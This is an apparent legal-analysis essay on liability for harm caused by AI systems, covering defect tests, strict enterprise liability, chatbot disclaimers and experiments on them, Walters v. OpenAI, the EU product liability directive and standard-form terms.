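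The European Parliament changed its view in a similar way. In 2017 it asked the European Commission to consider giving sophisticated robots legal status as "electronic persons". By 2020 it had decided this was unnecessary, because harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system.

Abbott avoids the worst of this problem by making the supplier pay. But a court that judges only the AI's act can still overlook a bad decision by the developer. Suppose a child runs out so close to a self-driving car that no human could have stopped, but the developer had left out a cheap sensor that would have let the car stop in time. The car did no worse than a careful person, so the developer isn't liable until computers become the standard of comparison. A court using the risk-utility test would consider the missing sensor straight away.

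### Harm without a defect

A system can also cause harm while working as it should. Chagal-Feferkorn, in *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?* (2019), imagines a medical program that must decide whether to treat a disease. Without treatment, 99 of every 100 patients will recover and one will die. She counts the death as 100 units of harm and the side effects of each unnecessary treatment as 10.

Treating everyone causes 99 × 10 = 990 units of harm, and treating no one causes 100. The program can't identify the one patient who needs treatment, so it correctly recommends treating no one, and that patient dies. Chagal-Feferkorn sees no defect because the program made the decision we would want it to make.

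That conclusion depends on how heavily a death is weighted against side effects. If a death counted as 1,000 units, treating no one would cause 1,000 units of harm and treating everyone would cause slightly less. A court that finds no defect therefore accepts someone's judgement of how many side effects are as bad as a death.

The example also poses a problem for the consumer expectations test. The patient surely expected the program not to let her die of a treatable disease, but beforehand she might have chosen the policy that exposed her to the lowest expected harm. Chagal-Feferkorn doesn't pursue this. She discusses the test only briefly, as a form of strict liability that most states have abandoned for the risk-utility test, and notes the old objections about bystanders and obvious dangers.

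She allows that product liability could still apply to such programs. Ordinary products can also cause harm without being defective, as when a worn tyre bursts despite proper warnings about replacing it. A medical program that ignored critical information available to it would probably be defective. She asks which systems product liability suits and which are "thinking algorithms" that may need a different regime.

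### A checklist instead of autonomy

Chagal-Feferkorn rejects autonomy as a way to draw that line. Scales of autonomy measure different things, such as how often a person intervenes or how well the system adapts to new conditions. A military drone may find targets by itself but need a person's permission to fire. A robot vacuum chooses its own route and replaces a human cleaner, yet hardly anyone thinks it needs a special law. Even a precise autonomy score wouldn't show whether product liability was desirable.

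The robot vacuum also challenges Abbott's definition, since it does a task a person could do and determines how to do it. This may matter less in practice than it seems. In South Korea, a robot vacuum sucked up the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. A careful cleaner wouldn't have done that, so the vacuum's maker could be liable in negligence as well as for a defect.

Chagal-Feferkorn starts instead from the purposes of product liability, which are to make products safer and compensate victims without discouraging useful technology. Liability can do little to improve safety if the maker can't foresee or control what its system does. A radiation machine that selects and weighs its own medical sources is harder to make safer than one that delivers the dose a technician enters.

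From these purposes she derives a list of features, most of which make product liability less suitable because they reduce the maker's foresight and control or make errors harder to prevent. She applies the list to four systems in a table, where a plus sign counts against product liability, a question mark means the answer is uncertain, and a dash means the feature is absent.

| Feature | Robot vacuum | Autopilot | Driverless car | Robo-doctor |
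|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate can't be measured | – | – | – | – |
| Handles more than two of four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, acting) without fixed instructions | – | – | + | + |
| Chooses what type of information to collect | – | – | ? | + |
| Chooses its own sources | – | – | – | + |
| Relies on constantly changing sources | – | – | – | + |
| Replaces professionals in a complex field | – | ? | ? | + |
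| Makes life-and-death decisions | – | + | + | + |
| Must decide in real time | – | + | + | ? |
| Plus signs | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The autopilot here is an aircraft autopilot, and the robo-doctor is a future system that takes over all of a doctor's functions. A chatbot that searches the web to answer medical questions would probably score closer to the robo-doctor than to the driverless car.

The checklist is much easier to use than a measure of autonomy, but it has no cut-off score and gives every feature equal weight. Some features also conflict. An unpredictable new system is harder to make safe, which counts against product liability, but insurers may be reluctant to cover it, which leaves victims needing product liability more. The checklist could also reward the wrong choices. If the replacement regime were more lenient, a developer could qualify for it by giving up control over its system's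 sources.

Chagal-Feferkorn doesn't choose that replacement. She lists proposals to treat makers or users like employers, parents or owners of dangerous animals, as well as insurance schemes and a reasonableness test for the system itself. In an earlier article, she favoured a reasonableness test for algorithms that replace professional judgement. The 2019 checklist only sorts systems and doesn't settle whether those with many plus signs should face more or less liability.

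### Paying without proof of defect

Strict enterprise liability would go further. According to Abbott, David Vladeck argued in 2014 that different liability rules may be needed when an injury can't be traced to a defect in design, manufacturing or programming. Huberman (2020), in *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, describes the gap that worries such writers, in which blameless victims bear the loss if a machine's learned behaviour can't be traced to a wrongful act by its designer, maker or user. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, similarly expects that people injured by those who use AI in their decisions will regularly lose under current negligence law.

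The main reason for dropping the defect requirement is that a defect in an opaque system is hard to prove. Without it, a claimant would still have to prove that the AI caused her injury, but not that the AI was defective.

The rule could also encourage safety without requiring a court to weigh costs and benefits. In the drug-dose case, suppose again that the filter prevents one of two yearly injuries, each costing the equivalent of $3 per user. The developer pays $6 per user in damages without the filter, but only $5 with it: $3 in damages and $2 for the filter. It therefore has a reason to install the filter even if no claimant could prove that leaving it out was a defect.

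This works only if the developer pays for every relevant kind of harm. In the example of the 100 patients, a developer that paid for both the death and the side effects would still choose not to treat. But if courts held that the disease had caused the death, the developer would pay only for side effects and would have a reason never to treat anyone, even when treatment was the better choice. Removing the defect requirement leaves courts with hard questions about causation.

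### The cost of insuring twice

Geistfeld objects that this case for strict enterprise liability overlooks the cost of insurance. According to the torts scholar Christopher Robinette, Geistfeld argues that businesses' liability insurance often pays for injuries that victims' own policies, such as health insurance, already cover. Consumers fund the extra coverage through higher prices, so they pay twice to insure some of the same losses.

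Suppose the user's health insurance would cover $200,000 of her $300,000 loss. Her premiums already pay for that coverage, but under strict enterprise liability the chatbot's price would also include the cost of covering the full $300,000. Geistfeld concludes that even if the rule made AI safer, it could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off unless the gain in safety exceeded the added cost of insurance.

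The size of that added cost is an empirical question. Duplication would fall if health insurers recovered their payments from developers and passed the savings on in lower premiums. Many victims also have no insurance or too little. But lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate them. Chagal-Feferkorn cites studies in which product liability claimants received only 37 to 57 per cent of what defendants paid. Strict enterprise liability might raise that share by removing disputes over defects, but it would also bring many more claims.

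### One rule for all AI?

*Rethinking Robot Liability* (Henderson 2026) opposes strict liability for all AI, partly because AI systems pose very different risks. An AI-enabled treadmill, for example, is much less dangerous than an AI demolition robot. This objection is weakened by the fact that liability costs depend on the harm a product causes, so a treadmill that rarely hurts anyone would cost its maker little under strict liability.

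He also thinks negligence and product liability will work better than their critics expect, because courts have long adapted both to new technologies. He would add specific legislation where AI could cause a catastrophe, and rely on insurance for most harms that existing law leaves uncompensated. Insurance could pay the user who received the wrong dose even if she couldn't prove a defect. It would do less to encourage the developer to install a filter, unless the developer's premiums depended on its safety record.

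Henderson's remaining objection is that a special rule for AI would be unfair. If a human driver and a self-driving car caused the same injury while taking the same care, the rule would compensate only the self-driving car's victim, and he argues that no current theory of tort law can justify that difference. Supporters of strict liability could answer that a human driver can explain what happened, whereas an opaque system leaves its victim with much less to investigate. That answer would justify a special rule only for systems whose failures are hard to explain, not for everything sold as AI.

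## How warnings and disclaimers change what consumers may expect

Many chatbots carry a notice such as "this chatbot can make mistakes". Under the consumer expectations test, such a notice could decide a case, because someone who has read it may expect less of the product.

A notice could inform the user of a danger, so that she checks an answer before acting on it. It could also lower the expectations a court uses to judge the product, or limit by contract what the developer has to pay. A warning gives information about dangers or safe use, while a disclaimer denies responsibility or tells people not to rely on the product. The same notice can be both, so a court has to ask which effect the developer claims for it.

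### What the law lets a notice do

Under comment j to section 402A, a seller may have to give directions or a warning to keep a product from being unreasonably dangerous. If the seller gives a warning, it may assume that people will read and follow it, and a product that is safe when they do is not defective. In the drug-dose case, the developer could argue that its chatbot is safe for anyone who checks important answers, as the notice tells them to. Read literally, comment j would defeat the user's claim even though a $2 filter would have prevented her injury.

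The Restatement (Third) rejects that result. Under comment l to section 2, a manufacturer that could reasonably have designed out a danger can't just warn about it and leave much of the risk in place. This is because warnings don't reach everyone, and the people they do reach may be inattentive or have little motive to comply.

A warning can still affect the comparison of costs and benefits. If a notice led half of the people who would have been injured to check their dose first, the filter would save $1.50 per user instead of $3. Leaving it out would then be reasonable, because it costs $2. If the notice changed nobody's behaviour, the filter would still be worth buying.

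Under both Restatements, a seller cannot use a contract to escape liability for physical injury. Under comment m to section 402A, a disclaimer does not affect the consumer's claim, and section 18 of the Restatement (Third) has a similar rule for injuries from new products. If the terms of service denied all liability for wrong doses, the user could still bring her product claim. But the developer could argue that the disclaimer gave her reason to expect wrong doses.

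### Who sets the standard?

Geistfeld gives warnings a larger role. He answers the perfection tax by arguing that people don't expect perfection once they have been adequately warned of a product's "inherent dangers", in the words of the summary in The ALI Adviser. Under his tort warranty, a developer can change what people expect by warning them about a danger, but it can't use a disclaimer to avoid liability for failing to meet the expectations they still have.

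A warning can make the consumer expectations test more workable by supplying the definite expectation that people otherwise lack. If a developer tells users that its filter catches half of all dangerous doses and tests show that it catches a third, the court can compare the two rates.

But the developer chooses the figure. Suppose a better filter, costing another $1 per user, would catch the remaining dangerous doses and save another $3. A developer that truthfully describes the weaker filter has met the expectations it created, so the test gives it no reason to buy the better one. Makers could then set their own standard, much as they could once rely on a danger being obvious. Competition might discourage this, since customers might leave for a rival after a frank warning, but only if they notice and care about the warning.

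The strength of this objection depends on what Geistfeld means by "inherent." If the word covers any danger the product happens to have, the objection stands. The narrower reading, which is easier to defend, covers only dangers that no reasonable design could remove. On that reading, the developer can't rely on a warning to justify leaving out the $1 improvement, which would answer most of the objection. But the court would have to weigh costs and benefits to decide which dangers are inherent, and that brings risk-utility back into the test.

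### General notices, specific warnings and advertising

A general warning appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't help users tell them apart. A specific warning might state that the chatbot gets one dose question in 1,000 wrong, that a wrong dose can kill, and that users should confirm any dose with a pharmacist. This is much more useful to them, and a much better basis for judging what they expected. But the error rate is only an average, so a user could believe it and still expect her own answer to be right.

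In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that ordinary people can't be expected to foresee how AI will fail, because its behaviour often differs from human behaviour in surprising ways. Developers are better placed to find out, so she would make them responsible for testing their systems and telling the public what they learn. She would give weight to published analyses of a model's behaviour and to independent tests on realistic uses. By that standard, a disclaimer that an AI "can make mistakes" gives the public almost no information.

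Advertising can also undo a warning. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* that the organisation that posts a disclaimer usually markets the system too, and promoting it as reliable invites users to treat its answers as already checked. They cite a $193,000 penalty that the U.S. Federal Trade Commission imposed on DoNotPay for marketing its chatbot, without evidence, as equivalent to a human lawyer.

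That was a consumer protection case, but advertising also matters in sales law. Fortnow and Kim write in *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services* that factual claims in an advertisement can create an express warranty, a promise about the goods that the seller generally may not disclaim. A court applying the consumer expectations test would have good reason to read the advertisement and the notice together. A developer that advertised its chatbot as being as accurate as a pharmacist could hardly argue that a line of small print led users to expect wrong doses.

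A company may be responsible for its chatbot's misleading statements even if it gives the correct information elsewhere. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was on the same website.

### Experiments on AI disclaimers

Comment j lets sellers assume that people heed warnings. Recent experiments give only limited support to that assumption for general AI notices.

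*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 186 fourth-year medical students read three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the students read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other. One group also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9 per cent of the time with the notice and 15.3 per cent without it.

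The trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.46 to 2.59 for the odds ratio. The students were also wary to begin with, giving the advice about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier research. This left little room for a notice to make them more cautious. Someone looking up a dose at home may be more trusting.

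A reminder to verify AI advice did help in one part of an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (*To Rely or Not to Rely*, 2024). They recruited 400 online workers in the United States to answer two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered first alone and then again after seeing advice from the language model GPT-4o. Good and bad advice were about equally common, and one group's advice ended with the reminder.

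On the logic questions, the reminder made people significantly better at following good advice and ignoring bad advice. On the jar task, people gave the advice less weight but became no better at telling good advice from bad. The reminder did not significantly improve the accuracy of their final answers on either task. Bo and colleagues add that a fixed reminder may lose its effect as people get used to it.

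Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, tested different positions for a disclaimer. His 52 respondents, most of them highly educated, gave 378 sets of ratings to short passages about finance, medicine and AI. On a five-point scale, they rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.40 when it appeared in bold at the end and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. Position had no statistically significant effect. That respondents gave a disclaimer's influence a middling rating even when there was none suggests that the question didn't measure much. Some respondents took the AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty, and one reported more confidence in the information. This possibility merits further study, but the responses don't show that disclaimers generally increase trust.

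Blanchard and colleagues reviewed the wider research and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In a 2025 experiment they describe, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI without reducing the influence of particular false claims. More specific information looks more promising. In a 2023 study, descriptions of where a system tended to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task.

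These experiments measured trust, perceived accuracy or reliance rather than how safe people expected an AI system to be. A person can rely on a system while expecting it to fail occasionally, so the results are of little direct use in applying the consumer expectations test. They are more useful for the risk-utility test, where a court needs to know whether a notice would have prevented injuries.

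### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In May 2025, a Georgia court gave disclaimers considerable weight in a defamation case. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) reports that, after several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a fictitious answer linking the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement. Riehl found out within an hour and a half that this was false. Walters sued OpenAI, and the court ruled against him without a trial.

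Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that a defamation claimant in Georgia must show that people could reasonably understand the statement as describing actual facts about him. The judge decided that a reasonable reader in the position of Riehl, the ChatGPT user, could not have understood the answer that way without trying to verify it. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, and he had seen repeated disclaimers. The lawsuit he asked about was also more recent than the information available to the version he was using. The claim failed separately because Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault and could not recover damages.

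Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks Walters's case against OpenAI was too weak to teach much. Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damages, and he offered nothing to rebut OpenAI's expert. But Goldman notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat such claims, there is little point in suing over chatbot defamation. He also worries that the judge measured OpenAI against industry practice, which a company of its size largely sets for itself. This resembles the objection that makers could use warnings to set the standard they are judged by.

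The ruling shows that a judge may use a notice, together with a user's experience, to decide what that user would reasonably believe, but not that a notice makes a chatbot safe enough. The judge considered a reader with Riehl's knowledge, while the consumer expectations test concerns an ordinary consumer. Riehl also checked the answer before it did any harm, whereas the user in the drug-dose case took the drug.

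The reasoning on negligence doesn't apply to strict product claims either, because care is no defence to them. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release a system it knew would hallucinate. The judge replied that this argument would impose strict liability, by making OpenAI liable for every error however careful it had been.

### People a notice doesn't protect

The disclaimers counted against Walters whether or not he had seen them. This makes sense in defamation, because a false statement does little damage to someone's reputation if its only reader doesn't believe it. In physical injury cases, however, a driver's doubts about Autopilot protect a pedestrian only if they make the driver watch the road. In *Benavides*, Tesla argued that the driver should have paid attention and intervened, but Rane notes that this did not persuade the jury.

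If a court judged a car by its driver's expectations, a message on the dashboard could weaken the claim of a pedestrian who never saw it. The court could avoid this by asking what the public expects of cars on the road.

Children may see a warning without understanding or acting on it. A notice that a chatbot's characters aren't real might satisfy an adult but do little for a 14-year-old who has become attached to one. If a developer can foresee that children will use its product, a notice written for adults is poor evidence of what those children expect.

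### The European rule

According to the preamble of the European directive (Council of the EU, 2024), warnings "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe", because the standard is the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. Makers can't avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. Foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. A maker that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should also remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, which leaves little room for a defence that users knew AI was unpredictable.

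A clear warning could still help show that a product was not defective, because courts must consider its presentation and labelling when they decide. Courts may also reduce damages when the injured person was partly at fault, which could include ignoring a specific warning. But the maker can't limit its liability to the injured person by contract.

The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) has since made the directive apply one day earlier, to products released after 8 December 2026.

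### Standard-form contracts

Fortnow and Kim argue that, until AI-specific regulation exists, courts should not enforce standard-form terms that replace the ordinary rules of tort and commercial law. Users can't negotiate these terms and rarely read them. OpenAI's terms in August 2023 offered its services "as is" and capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Fortnow and Kim would enforce only the terms that govern the licence and how people may use the software.

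A cap like this could remove most of the incentive to make a chatbot safer. A user who paid $20 a month would recover at most $240 of her $300,000 loss. With one such injury for every 100,000 users, the developer's expected damages would fall from $3 per user to about a quarter of a cent. The developer would then have no financial reason to buy a filter that costs $2 per user.

The cap would not apply to her physical injury if a court treated the chatbot as a product and followed either Restatement. The argument against standard-form terms therefore matters most when a court treats the chatbot as a service, or when the loss is purely financial. It also matters for arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private decision-maker. OpenAI's 2023 terms bound users to one unless they opted out within thirty days. Such a clause could leave a user's claim intact but prevent a court from ruling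 on what people may expect of a chatbot.
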